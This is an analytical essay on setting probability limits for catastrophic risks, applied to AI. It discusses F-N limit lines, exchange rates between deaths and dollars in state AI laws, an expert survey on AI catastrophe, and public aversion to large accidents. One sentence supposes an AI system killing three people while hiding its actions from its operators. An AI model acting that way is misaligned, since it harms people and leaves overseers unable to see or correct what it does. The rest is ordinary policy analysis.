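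Part of the gap exists because the rules cover different things. The Swiss limit applies to each 100 metres of tunnel, so a ten-kilometre tunnel with every section at the limit is allowed one accident with 1,000 or more deaths every 10 million years. The Dutch limit applies to each plant, so if the Netherlands had 1,000 plants at the limit, the country's total probability of such an accident would be 1 in a million a year. The British limit looks more lenient than the Swiss one partly because it covers whole communities along a transport route.

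But Hong Kong and the Netherlands both set limits for a single installation, and the Dutch limit is still ten times stricter for 10 deaths, a hundred times stricter for 100 and a thousand times stricter for 1,000. Their formulas have the same constant, 0.001, so all of the difference comes from the slope. Lewis found in 2007 that regulators' upper lines differed by a factor of more than 100, and he questioned the merits of the Dutch line because it was so restrictive.

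The choice of unit can also distort a limit. Dutch rules for transporting dangerous chemicals set a limit per kilometre and apply it to the most dangerous kilometre of the route. Ehrhart and colleagues object that this can miss danger spread along the rest of the route. They also reject dividing a route's total risk by its length, and recommend a single limit for the whole route. Suppose a 10-kilometre route and a 1,000-kilometre route each have a 1 in a million yearly chance of an accident with 1,000 deaths. The longer route has a hundredth of the risk per kilometre, although the expected number of deaths is the same. A limit per user or per query would have the same flaw for AI, since a company could meet it more easily as its product spread.

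### Where the numbers came from

No calculation can determine how much risk people ought to accept, according to the Federal Railroad Administration survey. Many regulators started with risks people already run. Lewis writes that the Health and Safety Executive based its upper limit for workers, a 1 in 1,000 yearly chance of death, on dangerous occupations such as mining, quarrying, demolition and deep-sea fishing. A German rule for transport starts from the death rate among children aged 5 to 15, the group least likely to die in accidents involving technology, sport and similar activities. That rate is 2 in 10,000 a year, and a new transport system may add at most 1 in 100,000.

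This approach assumes that people accept the risks they live with, but a miner may have had no better job to choose, and a child has not accepted anything. The limit also depends heavily on the comparison, since a regulator who compares a chemical plant with fishing boats will reach a much more lenient limit than one who compares it with the risks of childhood.

A Dutch advisory committee on flood defences tried to derive a limit for rare disasters from accident statistics as well. It proposed that for any hazardous activity in the country as a whole,

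E + 3σ ≤ 100β

where E is expected deaths a year and σ is their standard deviation, a measure of how far deaths in a given year tend to be from the average. The factor β is smaller when people do not choose the risk or gain nothing from it. If 1,000 plants each have a probability p of an accident that kills n people, σ is about n√(1,000p), and E is small enough to ignore. With β set at 0.03, the condition becomes 3n√(1,000p) ≤ 3, which simplifies to

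p ≤ 0.001 / n²

This matches the Dutch limit line exactly. TU Delft notes the match but does not claim that the government derived its line this way, and there is reason to doubt that it did. The corresponding limit on individual risk for factories uses a β of 0.01, which would make the line nine times stricter. The choice of 0.03 looks more like a way to fit the existing rule than independent support for it.

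Copying is probably the most common way to set a limit. Koessler and colleagues say that most regulators appear to have adopted limits from other industries or countries, which may explain why so many use 1 in a million a year for individual risk. Ehrhart and colleagues similarly recommended the natural gas plant standard for trains, partly because experts had agreed on it and partly because its limits were in the middle of the range. When several countries use the same limit, it may therefore reflect one original judgement rather than several independent ones.

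Systematic cost-benefit analysis seems rare, and shipping is the main exception Koessler and colleagues found. Maritime regulators used company revenue to estimate how much benefit aviation provides for each death it causes, then required a similar ratio from ships. They chose aviation because it had good statistics and an excellent safety record. The method borrows a judgement from another industry, but the limit can rise or fall with the value of the activity.

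Companies without a regulatory limit sometimes set their own. Lewis imagines a company that thinks it could survive an accident with 10 or more deaths at most once every 10 years, and one with 100 or more deaths at most once every 300 years. A line through these points has a slope of about 1.5. If the company has 30 sites and divides the risk equally, each may have an accident with 100 or more deaths at most once every 9,000 years. These limits protect the company from shareholders, regulators and bad publicity. They would protect the public to the same extent only if the company's losses matched the harm it caused, which is unlikely for a disaster large enough to bankrupt it.

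### Have the limits made these industries safer?

The direct evidence that these limits reduce risk is weak, because the surveys by Lewis and by Ehrhart and colleagues compare the limits, not accident rates before and after regulators introduced them. Lewis reports that few modern oil, gas and petrochemical facilities with active safety programmes come close to the limit of 1 in 1,000 a year for workers, and that companies often choose targets for new designs that are up to ten times stricter. Modern facilities can therefore meet the limit, but a limit that nearly everyone meets easily may have changed little, and the safety programmes could have reduced the risk without it.

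Aviation's safety record is also hard to attribute to its probability limits. Over the same decades, airlines got better engines, pilots trained in simulators, and investigators studied crashes and recommended changes. The limits may have helped by forcing designers to add backup systems, but we cannot tell from a falling accident rate how much the limits contributed.

Simply comparing accident rates before and after a new limit would also tend to overstate the limit's effect because of its timing. TU Delft describes Dutch policy on industrial hazards as strongly driven by accidents, and governments that respond to a disaster usually change several rules at once. Accident rates are likely to fall after an unusually bad period even if nobody changes anything.

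For the largest accidents, even a perfect record provides little evidence that a plant meets the limit. If 1,000 Dutch plants operated for 50 years without an accident that killed 1,000 people, statisticians could conclude with 95% confidence only that the frequency was below about 1 in 17,000 a year for each plant, and the Dutch limit is 60,000 times stricter. If the probability of an accident that killed 50 people at a British site were ten times the limit, the site would still have a 90% chance of going 50 years without one.

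Records are more useful for minor failures. A fleet that flies a million hours a year should have no more than about 1,000 cases of any one minor failure, and its operators can count them. If they find 5,000, the engineers' estimates were wrong, and their estimates for rarer failures of the same equipment deserve less trust. At the catastrophic limit, the same fleet would average one case in a thousand years, so regulators have to rely on analysis of the design.

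## How can minor and mass-casualty harms be put on one scale?

The limit lines on an F-N graph cover only deaths, but an AI system could also injure people, empty bank accounts, black out a city or help a government spy on its citizens. To cover all these harms with one severity-weighted limit, a regulator has to compare them. It can either sort them into ordered bands, such as "minor" and "severe", or convert them into a common unit, such as deaths, so that they can be added together.

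Bands only rank harms, so a band 4 harm is worse than a band 2 harm but not necessarily twice as bad. An analyst could renumber the five bands 1, 2, 3, 5 and 9 without changing their order, but this can change which risk has the higher average. For example, one risk is certain to cause band 3 harm, while another has a 60% chance of causing band 2 harm and a 40% chance of causing band 4 harm. With the original numbers, the averages are 3 and 2.8, so the first risk looks worse. With the new numbers, they are 3 and 3.2, so the second does. Counting deaths avoids this problem, because ten deaths are always twice as many as five.

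Aviation regulators avoid putting minor and mass-casualty harms on one scale by giving each severity band its own probability limit and never adding the bands together. A regulator who wants a total needs a common unit for measuring harms in every band.

### Converting injuries and money into deaths

Britain's rail safety statistics combine deaths and injuries in a unit called "fatalities and weighted injuries". One death counts as much as 10 major injuries, 200 of the more serious minor injuries or 1,000 of the less serious ones. A disaster that causes 20 deaths, 300 major injuries and 5,000 of the more serious minor injuries therefore totals 20 + 30 + 25 = 75 death-equivalents.

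To include financial losses, governments use the value of a statistical life, which is the total people would pay for small reductions in risk that together prevent one death on average. If 100,000 people would each pay $132 to lower their own chance of dying by 1 in 100,000, the value is $13.2 million, the figure the US Department of Transportation used for 2023. That figure relies mainly on studies of how much more employers pay for dangerous jobs. If the disaster also destroys $2 billion of property, that adds about 152 death-equivalents, for a total of 227.

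Two thirds of the disaster's severity now comes from property, which shows how much the result depends on the conversion rate. The official figure is meant for small changes in many people's risk. It is little help in judging how bad it would be to lose a million people at once, and nobody would accept $13.2 trillion as fair payment for them. The figure also rises with income, so a worldwide limit that used each country's own figure would count a death in a poor country for less. A regulator could avoid that by using one value for everybody.

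### The exchange rates in definitions of catastrophe

Definitions of AI catastrophe often give one cut-off for the number of people harmed and another for money. Dividing the money by the number of people gives an implied value for one casualty. California's SB 53 sets its cut-offs at 50 casualties and $1 billion of property damage, which implies about $20 million a casualty. The property can be intangible, but according to the Emerging Technology Observatory's copy of the law, a fall in the value of shares doesn't count. An earlier draft, which the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection analysed, also used $1 billion but required more than 100 people, which implies about $10 million a casualty, so the implied value doubled before the bill became law.

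New York made the same change. The version of its RAISE Act that the legislature passed in June 2025 covered harm to 100 or more people or at least $1 billion in damage, according to the Transparency Coalition's *Guide to the RAISE Act* (2025). That implied $10 million a casualty. The governor signed the final version in March 2026, according to the legal alert *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), and it takes effect in January 2027. The amended text, in the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, has the same cut-offs as California's law.

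A survey of AI experts in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) uses a much lower value. Its worst category starts at one million deaths or $100 billion in losses.

| Definition | People | Money | Implied value of one casualty | $2 billion of damage equals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 and the final RAISE Act | More than 50 dead or seriously injured | More than $1 billion | $20 million | 100 casualties |
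| RAISE Act as passed in 2025 | 100 or more dead or seriously injured | At least $1 billion | $10 million | 200 casualties |
| Saeri and colleagues | More than 1 million dead | $100 billion or more | $100,000 | 20,000 deaths |

OpenAI's later Preparedness Framework uses thousands of casualties or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage as its threshold, which implies roughly $100 million per casualty. The dollar-per-casualty rates therefore differ by a factor of about 1,000. The state laws also count a serious injury the same as a death, whereas British rail statistics count a major injury as a tenth of a death, so 51 major injuries would count as 5.1 deaths.

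The people who chose these cut-offs may not have meant them as exchange rates. Suppose an incident kills 40 people and destroys $900 million of property. At $20 million a casualty, that equals 85 casualties, but it isn't a catastrophe under SB 53 because neither the deaths nor the damage reaches its cut-off. Legislators who wanted an exchange rate would have added the two kinds of harm together. The legislators who wrote SB 53 were deciding which incidents were serious enough for the law to cover, and a round number for each kind of harm is enough for that.

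If a regulator attached a probability limit to the cut-offs, they would start to work as exchange rates between deaths and dollars. Under the survey's definition, a system that could cause a $100 billion loss and kill nobody would face the same limit as one that could kill a million people, even though the million deaths would be 132 times as bad at the Department of Transportation's value of a statistical life.

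### What 272 experts predicted

Saeri and colleagues used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's answers and reasons, and then revise their own. They recruited 272 experts from 37 countries and ran three rounds in September, October and November 2025. Of these experts, 214 completed all three.

The survey covered 24 kinds of AI risk, from loss of privacy to weapons, and experts judged severity only for the kinds they knew about. For each, they divided 100 points among five severity bands according to how likely each level of harm was between 2025 and 2030. They did this once assuming that governments and companies would add no new AI precautions, and once assuming that they would make "pragmatic and cost-effective efforts".

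The bands covered ten kinds of harm. MIT FutureTech, the research group behind the survey, gives these definitions for three of them.

| Band | Deaths and injuries | Financial loss | Democracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Negligible | At most minor injuries | Under $10,000 | At most minor violations |
| 2. Minor | Moderate to severe injuries, no deaths | $10,000 to $1 million | Election interference |
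| 3. Substantial | 1 to 99 casualties | $1 million to $100 million | Systematic voter suppression |
| 4. Severe | Mass casualties, up to 1 million deaths | $100 million to $10 billion | Authoritarian takeover |
| 5. Catastrophic | More than 1 million deaths | $100 billion or more | Global democratic collapse or permanent authoritarian rule |

The experts on average gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe within five years if no new precautions are taken. These five had the highest average severity.

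| Risk | Average band | Chance of catastrophe in five years | With precautions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities, such as deception or weapons design | 3.49 | 21.5% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% | 12% |
| Races between developers or states | 3.49 | 16.6% | 7% |
| Concentration of power | 3.47 | 18.0% | 11% |
| False information | 3.44 | 12.8% | 5% to 10% |

Precautions lowered the average severity of every risk, but by no more than about half a band. Environmental harm (12%) and inequality and unemployment (11%) also stayed above 10%. No risk fell below 5%, or about 1% a year.

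Saeri and colleagues argue that a 10% chance of catastrophe in five years would be intolerable under many risk rules in other fields. Their claim holds up arithmetically, at least for deaths and money. That chance is about 2.1% a year, more than 200 times the most lenient limit that older industries set for accidents with 1,000 or more deaths. Even a catastrophe whose only harm was a $100 billion loss would equal about 7,600 deaths at the Department of Transportation's value of a statistical life. But those older limits apply to one plant or transport route, while the experts were judging a technology used worldwide. The comparison also assumes that the experts are right.

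There are good reasons to doubt the exact figures. The researchers invited 826 people directly or through colleagues, and 163 of them completed the survey. Others nominated themselves, and people worried about AI may have been more likely to do so. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that their experts have no forecasting record, and that specialists often give extreme outcomes far higher probabilities than people with such a record do. Forecasting tournaments have put the probability at 0.01% to 0.35% by 2030, but for events that kill about 800 million people, so the stricter definition explains part of the gap. The samples for some risks were also small, with only 34 experts claiming expertise in environmental harm.

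The effect of precautions is also uncertain, because the survey described them so briefly that experts may have imagined different policies. The results can't be combined into one probability of an AI catastrophe, either. A calculation that would turn 18 risks of 10% each into an 85% chance of at least one catastrophe assumes the risks are independent, but the researchers warn that catastrophes are probably correlated. The categories also overlap, since a biological weapon designed with AI fits under both dangerous capabilities and weapons.

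The survey is hard to use for a severity-weighted limit mainly because it mixed different kinds of harm. If a risk could cause several kinds, experts had to rate it by whichever reached the highest band. A 12.8% chance of catastrophe from false information could therefore mean a million deaths, an economic collapse or a worldwide loss of trust, and the published average doesn't separate them. Without that breakdown, nobody can turn the results into an F-N curve.

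The scale also has no band for losses between $10 billion and $100 billion. In pilot tests, the researchers found that some risks already caused more than $10 billion of damage a year, so they raised the financial cut-off for a catastrophe from $10 billion to $100 billion, but they left the top of band 4 at $10 billion.

### What averages and risk matrices hide

Averaging band numbers tends to hide differences in the chance of catastrophe. The top three risks in the survey have the same average band, although the chance of catastrophe is about five percentage points lower for one of them. MIT FutureTech's *Severity × Likelihood* illustrates the average with a risk that has probabilities of 20%, 30%, 30%, 15% and 5% for bands 1 to 5. The average is 2.55, which sounds like harm between minor and substantial.

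Assigning death counts to the bands gives a different impression. The figures below use the approximate logarithmic midpoints of bands 3 and 4 and the minimum of band 5.

| Band | Probability | Assumed deaths | Expected deaths over five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 30% | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 30% | 10 | 3 |
| 4 | 15% | 10,000 | 1,500 |
| 5 | 5% | 1,000,000 | 50,000 |

The 5% chance of a catastrophe (band 5) accounts for 97% of the 51,503 expected deaths. That share depends on the assumed death tolls, because band 4 covers an extremely wide range. If every band 4 event killed a million people, band 5 would account for only 25% of expected deaths. If every band 5 event also killed 100 million people, its share would return to 97%.

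A second risk, with a 45% chance of band 2 harm and a 55% chance of band 3 harm, also averages 2.55. But it causes only 5.5 expected deaths, while the first risk causes about 9,000 times as many. MIT FutureTech plots each risk's average against its chance of causing at least band 3 harm, with the most urgent risks in the upper right. The second risk would appear above the first, because its chance of at least band 3 harm is 55% and the first risk's is 50%. A reader who used this chart to set priorities would rank the second risk higher, though it is far less deadly.

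The chart resembles a risk matrix, the kind of grid that French planners use near hazardous plants and that companies use to decide which hazards to deal with first. In *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (2008), the risk analyst Louis Anthony Cox argued that these grids can put very different risks in the same cell and can rank a smaller risk above a larger one. He calculated that a typical matrix can correctly and unambiguously compare fewer than a tenth of randomly chosen pairs of hazards. He found that matrices perform worst when severe events are rarer than mild ones, as is usually the case with disasters.

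Suppose a company uses the survey's five severity bands and adds five bands of yearly probability. Probability band 2 runs from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000, and band 4 from 1 in 100 to 1 in 10. The company scores each risk by multiplying its severity band number by its probability band number.

| Hazard | Yearly probability | Deaths | Score | Expected deaths a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software fault | 1 in 50 (band 4) | 2 (band 3) | 12 | 0.04 |
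| Biological attack | 1 in 5,000 (band 2) | 2 million (band 5) | 10 | 400 |

The company would deal with the software fault first, although the attack causes 10,000 times as many expected deaths.

The problem is smaller if each severity and probability band covers a factor of ten and the company adds the band numbers instead of multiplying them, because the scores then roughly follow expected deaths. But an accident that kills 10 people with a yearly probability of 1 in 1,000 can still outrank one that kills 9 with a yearly probability of 1 in 110, even though the second causes about eight times as many expected deaths.

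Defenders of matrices reply that companies use them because they don't have good numbers. A team can fill in a grid in an afternoon, and people without statistical training can take part and challenge the result. Even Cox recommended caution rather than a ban. This defence is reasonable for a first look at a long list of hazards, but it is weaker for a limit. Anyone who puts a hazard in a band of 100 to 10,000 deaths has already given a rough number. If the probability band is 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 a year, expected deaths are between 0.1 and 100 a year. That range shows the team's uncertainty, which a single score would hide, and a regulator can compare both ends of it with a limit.

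### Harms that resist conversion

Some harms, such as the loss of political rights, have no agreed equivalent in deaths. Economists can study how much extra pay people accept for dangerous work, but they have no such data on what people would accept for losing the right to vote. A dictatorship could also last indefinitely and harm people not yet born. Many people think rights should not be traded at all. On that view, a company should not be able to offset a higher risk of political repression by preventing some accidents.

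The Delphi survey's scale puts permanent authoritarian rule in the same band as a million deaths, but Saeri and colleagues suggest that 100 million might be closer. If, for illustration, the whole 18% chance of catastrophe from concentration of power referred to permanent authoritarian rule, the expected death-equivalents over five years would be 180,000 counting such rule as a million deaths and 18 million counting it as 100 million. The experts' average chances of catastrophe for the five most severe risks differ by a factor of less than two, so a hundredfold change in the conversion rate would matter far more than the differences between those chances.

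When the experts named up to three risks that concerned them most, overreliance on AI ranked eighth, although it ranked twentieth for severity. The researchers think the scale may leave out some of the experts' concerns, or that risks outside people's own fields may have come to mind more easily.

SB 53 and the RAISE Act leave political harm out of their definitions. If a group used AI to seize a government with few casualties and little property damage, neither law would class the takeover as a catastrophe.

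A regulator could instead set separate limits for harms that are hard to put on a common scale. For example, it might require the yearly probability that a system enables someone to seize a national government illegally to stay below 1 in 100,000, however few people would die. The regulator would not have to decide how many deaths are equivalent to losing a democracy, and a developer could not offset a higher risk of a coup with a lower risk of accidents.

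Separate limits still involve some comparison between harms. If the regulator set the same limit of 1 in 100,000 a year for coups and for accidents with 1,000 deaths, it would in effect treat the two as equally tolerable. A single limit for coups would be another fixed probability target, so a junta that lasts a week would count the same as a dictatorship that lasts a century.

Ordered severity bands are more useful for setting separate probability limits than for calculating a weighted total. A regulator could set one limit for AI-enabled election interference, a stricter one for the takeover of a country and the strictest for permanent authoritarian rule across the world. It would have to decide how rare each should be, but it would not need to add the harms together.

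## How fast should the permitted probability fall as deaths rise?

A regulator who measures severity in deaths doesn't need bands, because a formula can set the permitted frequency for any death toll. The usual formula is the limit line on the F-N graph:

F(N) ≤ C / N^α

Here F(N) is the yearly frequency of events that kill N or more people. The constant C sets the height of the line, so doubling C doubles the permitted frequency at every death toll. The slope α sets how fast the permitted frequency falls. When the death toll rises tenfold, the permitted frequency falls by a factor of 10 if α is 1 and 100 if α is 2.

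One point and a slope determine the line. The British figure for hazardous sites, 50 deaths at 1 in 5,000 a year, can serve as the point. C is then 50 × 1/5,000 = 0.01 if α = 1, and 50² × 1/5,000 = 0.5 if α = 2.

| Deaths (N) | Permitted yearly frequency, α = 1 | Permitted yearly frequency, α = 2 | How many times stricter α = 2 is |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1 in 5,000 | 1 in 5,000 | 1 |
| 1,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 5 in 10 million | 20 |
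| 1 million | 1 in 100 million | 5 in 10 trillion | 20,000 |
| 8 billion | 1.25 in a trillion | About 8 in 10²¹ | 160 million |

The choice of slope changes the limit by a factor of about 20 for an ordinary industrial accident and by a factor of 160 million for an event that kills everyone alive.

### How many deaths a year the line permits

The line also limits expected deaths, because they equal the sum of F(N) over every whole number of deaths, starting at one. An accident that kills three people, for example, adds its frequency to F(1), F(2) and F(3), once for each death.

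For events that kill 50 or more people, each of the first 50 terms equals F(50), because every such event kills at least 50. Expected deaths from these events are therefore

50 × F(50) + F(51) + F(52) + … + F(8 billion)

Suppose a system lies exactly on the line at every death toll from 50 to 8 billion. The first term is 50 × 1/5,000 = 0.01 for either slope. With α = 1, the remaining terms are 0.01/51 + 0.01/52 + …, which add up to about 0.01 × ln(8 billion / 50), or 0.19, so the limit allows about 0.20 expected deaths a year. With α = 2, the remaining terms are 0.5/51² + 0.5/52² + …, which add up to about 0.01, so the limit allows about 0.02.

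With α = 1, the limit allows accidents that kill ten times as many people to happen a tenth as often, so each tenfold range of death tolls adds the same number of expected deaths. The limit allows 0.01 × ln 10, or about 0.023, expected deaths a year from accidents that kill 1,000 to 10,000 people, and the same number from those that kill 1 million to 10 million. About half of the 0.20 expected deaths allowed each year come from events that kill at least a million people.

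With α = 2, each tenfold range of death tolls adds only a tenth as many expected deaths as the one before. Accidents with 50 to 500 deaths make up about 90% of the total, while events that kill a million or more are allowed to cause only one expected death per million years. The steeper line's extra strictness therefore applies almost entirely to the largest events.

These totals are the most the line permits. When α = 1, a system that has only one possible accident and lies exactly on the line causes 0.01 expected deaths a year, whether the accident would kill a hundred people or a million.

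### What counts as catastrophe aversion

TU Delft calls a line with a slope of 1 "risk neutral" and one with a slope of 2 "risk averse". The risk consultant Høj shows in *F-N Criterion lines* that the slope works like an exponent on deaths. With a slope of 2, an accident that kills 10 people counts as much as 100 accidents that kill one person each. Anyone who wants a slope above 1 therefore needs a reason to think that deaths are worse when they happen together, a view known as catastrophe aversion.

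*Attitudes Toward Catastrophe* (Rheinberger and Treich, 2016) compares risks with the same expected deaths and calls a risk more catastrophic if its possible death tolls are more spread out. A catastrophe-averse person prefers the risk with less spread, a neutral person is indifferent, and a "catastrophe accepting" person prefers the risk with more.

They illustrate this with the American president and vice-president, who do not travel together. Suppose any plane has a 1% chance of crashing. If the two share a plane, there is a 1% chance that both die. If they fly separately, there is a 1.98% chance that exactly one dies and a 0.01% chance that both do. Expected deaths are 0.02 either way, but separate flights make it much less likely that the country loses both leaders at once.

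The economist Thomas Schelling described a case in which the opposite choice seems better. A family of four has to fly, and one of the four available planes is defective, but nobody knows which. If each takes a different plane, one of them is certain to die and the other three will grieve. If they fly together, there is a 1 in 4 chance that all four die, and otherwise they all survive. Schelling thought society should encourage them to take the same plane. Whether deaths are worse when they happen together seems to depend on what the survivors lose.

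### Reasons to weight large accidents more heavily

Large disasters can disrupt a society in ways that scattered deaths don't. A country can usually absorb 1,000 separate fatal accidents in a year, because the hospitals, employers and families around each victim keep going. If 1,000 people die in one small town in an afternoon, the town may lose the doctors and officials who would have looked after the survivors.

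A very large disaster may leave a society unable to recover. Rheinberger and Treich point out that it can destroy the institutions people rely on to deal with disasters. Courts would probably not be operating after a large asteroid strike, for example, so the threat of a lawsuit does little to prevent harm on that scale.

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein makes a similar argument with three imaginary environmental problems, each of which causes 200 expected deaths. The first will certainly kill 200 people, the second has a 50% chance of killing 400, and the third has a one in a million chance of killing 200 million. Sunstein would give the third problem priority. He argues that losing about two thirds of the American population would harm society far more than a million times as much as losing 200 people.

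A disaster can also damage public trust far from where it happens. Rheinberger and Treich cite a study which found that, after the Fukushima accident in Japan, people living near a nuclear plant in China thought a nuclear accident much more likely and the risk much less acceptable than before. If people abandon a useful technology after one disaster, they lose benefits they might have kept if the deaths had been scattered.

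The last argument is that a society can learn from small accidents. If a machine kills one person a week, engineers can find the fault and regulators can order a recall, so the deaths are unlikely to continue for a thousand weeks. An accident that kills 1,000 people at once leaves no time for correction. This means that a calculation with a constant accident rate overstates the deaths from small, frequent accidents compared with a single large one, but it doesn't mean that clustered deaths are worse. The argument is most persuasive for events that nobody could reverse, such as the release of a pathogen that keeps spreading.

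### What aversion can cost

The main argument against aversion is that each victim loses as much whether or not others die at the same time. A regulator who gives extra weight to large accidents may therefore let more people die overall.

Suppose a government can afford either safer road crossings, which would prevent ten separate deaths a year, or a chemical plant upgrade, which would prevent an accident that kills 1,000 people once in 1,000 years, but not both. The crossings would save ten lives a year on average, and the upgrade would save one. But if the government scores each accident by the square of its deaths, the crossings score 10 a year and the upgrade scores 1,000. It would choose the upgrade, and nine more people would die each year on average. Standard cost-benefit analysis avoids this result because it multiplies expected deaths by the value of a statistical life, so each death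 counts the same however many people die in the accident.

Keeney (1980) proved in *Equity and Public Risk* that aversion to catastrophe can also conflict with fairness. Suppose a community of 100 must do a dangerous job. It can either send one person to certain death or share the work so that each person has an independent 1 in 100 chance of dying. Either way, the average is one death. Sharing the risk is fairer, but it brings a 26% chance that two or more people die, so someone averse to catastrophe would prefer to send the one person.

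Keeney's proof assumes that people's risks are independent, so it is less relevant to the largest disasters. If an explosion would kill either everyone in a town or no one, each resident faces the same risk. Separate accidents could also expose all the residents to equal risks, so fairness before the event gives no reason to prefer one large disaster or many separate accidents. Rheinberger and Treich note that the outcome afterwards is most equal if everybody or nobody dies. This equality could count in favour of the larger disaster only if a regulator treated the absence of survivors as a benefit, which is hard to justify.

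Slovic, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1984), in *Modeling the Societal Impact of Fatal Accidents*, reject any exponent. They argue that no function of the number of deaths can capture an accident's effect on society, partly because people treat accidents as signals of future trouble. An AI system that killed three people while hiding its actions from its operators might alarm the public more than a bus crash that killed thirty. A steeper line would not account for this, because it still depends only on the death toll.

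Høj proposes estimating the indirect consequences of large accidents and adding them to the death toll. If an attack would kill 1 million people, and the collapse of hospitals would kill another 500,000, a regulator can enter 1.5 million deaths on a line with a slope of 1. Others can then check the hospital estimate, which they can't do when a single exponent of 2 covers panic, distrust and economic collapse together. This seems better wherever analysts can make even a rough estimate, but it works less well for harms such as lost trust, which have no obvious equivalent in deaths.

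### Are people averse to large accidents?

TU Delft says the motive for a slope of 2 is public aversion to large death tolls. American nuclear regulators wrote in 1975 that the public appeared to accept many small accidents more readily than rare, severe ones, even when the small accidents did more harm in total. Most studies that asked people directly have found the opposite.

Rheinberger and Treich list 19 results from studies in which people judged risks to other people's lives. Thirteen pointed to catastrophe acceptance, three to aversion, and three were mixed. In one study, Jones-Lee and Loomes questioned 222 people about safety on the London Underground. 20% agreed that 25 to 30 deaths in a single accident were worse than the same number in separate accidents, while 67% thought the separate accidents were worse. Asked how to spend a safety budget, 23% preferred to prevent large accidents.

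Slovic and his colleagues asked several hundred students whether they would rather reduce the frequency of accidents that kill one person or of accidents that kill 300. More than 70% chose to reduce the single-death accidents, even though reducing the large accidents would have cut expected deaths by 10%.

Rheinberger asked people to choose between road-safety policies that differed in how often accidents happened and how many people died in each accident. He estimated an exponent of 0.84, meaning people treated an accident with 10 deaths as about as bad as seven accidents with one death each. A limit line with that slope would permit more expected deaths from large accidents than from small ones.

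These results may partly reflect mistakes that a regulator shouldn't copy. Psychologists have found that people become less sensitive to each additional death as the numbers grow, a tendency called "psychophysical numbing". Someone who can't feel the difference between 1,000 and 10,000 deaths will worry too little about the larger accident. Some of Rheinberger's participants also said that planners were responsible for repeated small accidents but that rare large ones were random. That judgement about blame would be wrong for any disaster that a company could have foreseen.

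People's answers also depend on the wording. In an experiment by Tversky and Kahneman, a disease was expected to kill 600 people. Under one programme, 400 would certainly die, while the other had a one-third chance that nobody would die and a two-thirds chance that all 600 would. The certain result was chosen by 72% of people when the outcomes were described as lives saved, but by only 22% when the same outcomes were described as deaths. When Druckman later mentioned both deaths and lives saved, 43% chose it.

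Some experiments tested fairness more than attitudes to catastrophe. Keller and Sarin asked 53 people to divide a scarce serum among 100 islanders. Equal doses would leave everyone with a 10% chance of dying, while double doses for half of them would give that half a 5% chance and the others 15%. Expected deaths were 10 in both cases, and all but one participant chose equal doses. The review counts this as catastrophe acceptance because equal doses make the death toll slightly less predictable. But the standard deviation rises only from 2.96 deaths to 3, so probably no one chose equal doses for that reason. Participants' choices almost perfectly matched their views on which option was fairer.

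The main early evidence of aversion came from Hammerton, Jones-Lee and Abbott (1982), in *Equity and Public Risk: Some Empirical Results*. They asked 118 people to compare the certain death of one unidentified person in a group of 100 with an independent 1 in 100 risk for each member. Of the 118, 100 chose the certain death. But when Keller and Sarin repeated the experiment, 42 of 53 people chose the independent risk.

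The other two findings of aversion came from special settings. Hubert and colleagues interviewed 22 senior French officials and found strong aversion, but the officials were responsible for local safety and may have been thinking of the constraints of their jobs. Itaoka and colleagues found aversion when they asked people how much they would pay to reduce risks from power generation, including rare nuclear disasters. Participants focused more on how many people a nuclear accident would kill than on its probability.

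Rheinberger and Treich suggest that dread and lack of control explain why people were averse to nuclear accidents but not to road accidents. An AI disaster would probably feel more like a nuclear accident than a road accident, so people might be more averse to it than most of the studies suggest. But none of the 19 results concerns AI.

People can also choose differently after a disaster than before it. *The day after the disaster* (Liang, Rakow and colleagues, 2022) combined seven experiments in which 841 students repeatedly chose where to live in a simulated world. In one risky village, a disaster struck about once in 100 rounds and hit 90% of the houses. In another, disasters struck about once in 10 rounds but hit only 9% of the houses, so each house had the same 0.9% risk per round in both villages.

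Overall, the students chose the two risky villages about equally often. The shares were 30% and 29% when the risky villages yielded as many points on average as a safe one, and 23% and 25% when disasters took away more points. But the students were more likely to move away after a large disaster than after a small one. They played for points and a small bonus, and chose only for themselves, so the experiments show more about reactions to rare events than about the value of lives.

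People may also worry less about a danger they share with others. *Catastrophic Risk Perception and the Shared Burden Effect* (Manghi and Di Cagno, 2025) cites studies in which people were less willing to buy earthquake insurance when the risk was described as affecting their whole community. Some people may have expected the government or their neighbours to help. In a large enough catastrophe, nobody would be able to.

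The evidence is therefore a poor basis for claiming that the public demands a slope of 2. It is also a poor basis for a slope below 1, because wording, numbing and fairness affected the answers. Nearly all participants answered hypothetical questions, and researchers typically told them to ignore wider social costs, which are the main reason for aversion.

### Extending the line to millions of deaths

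In most of these studies, the questions involved fewer than 1,000 deaths. Of the studies Rheinberger and Treich list, only Sunstein's went above 100,000, with a question that included 200 million deaths. The British figure is for 50 deaths, and an event that kills a million people is 20,000 times as large.

Over that distance, a small error in the slope becomes a large error in the limit. If a regulator chooses a slope of 1.2 instead of 1, the limit is less than twice as strict at 1,000 deaths, but about seven times as strict at a million and 44 times as strict at 8 billion. A regulator could not determine which of those slopes is right from any survey or accident record.

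A slope of 2 also gives very large events an implausible weight. Høj starts with a value of 7 million Swiss francs for preventing one death. Preventing an accident with 1,000 deaths would then be worth 7 billion francs with a slope of 1, 7 trillion with a slope of 2 and 7,000 trillion with a slope of 3. With a slope of 2, preventing an accident with about 3,800 deaths would be worth 100 trillion francs, which is more than the value of all the goods and services the world produces in a year.

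At a million deaths, a slope of 2 treats one event as equivalent to a trillion separate deaths, or 125 times the number of people alive. A regulator might accept this slope between 10 and 100 deaths as a rough allowance for disruption. But the reasons for aversion to larger events don't justify it at every scale, because the disruption per death doesn't grow a thousandfold each time the death toll does.

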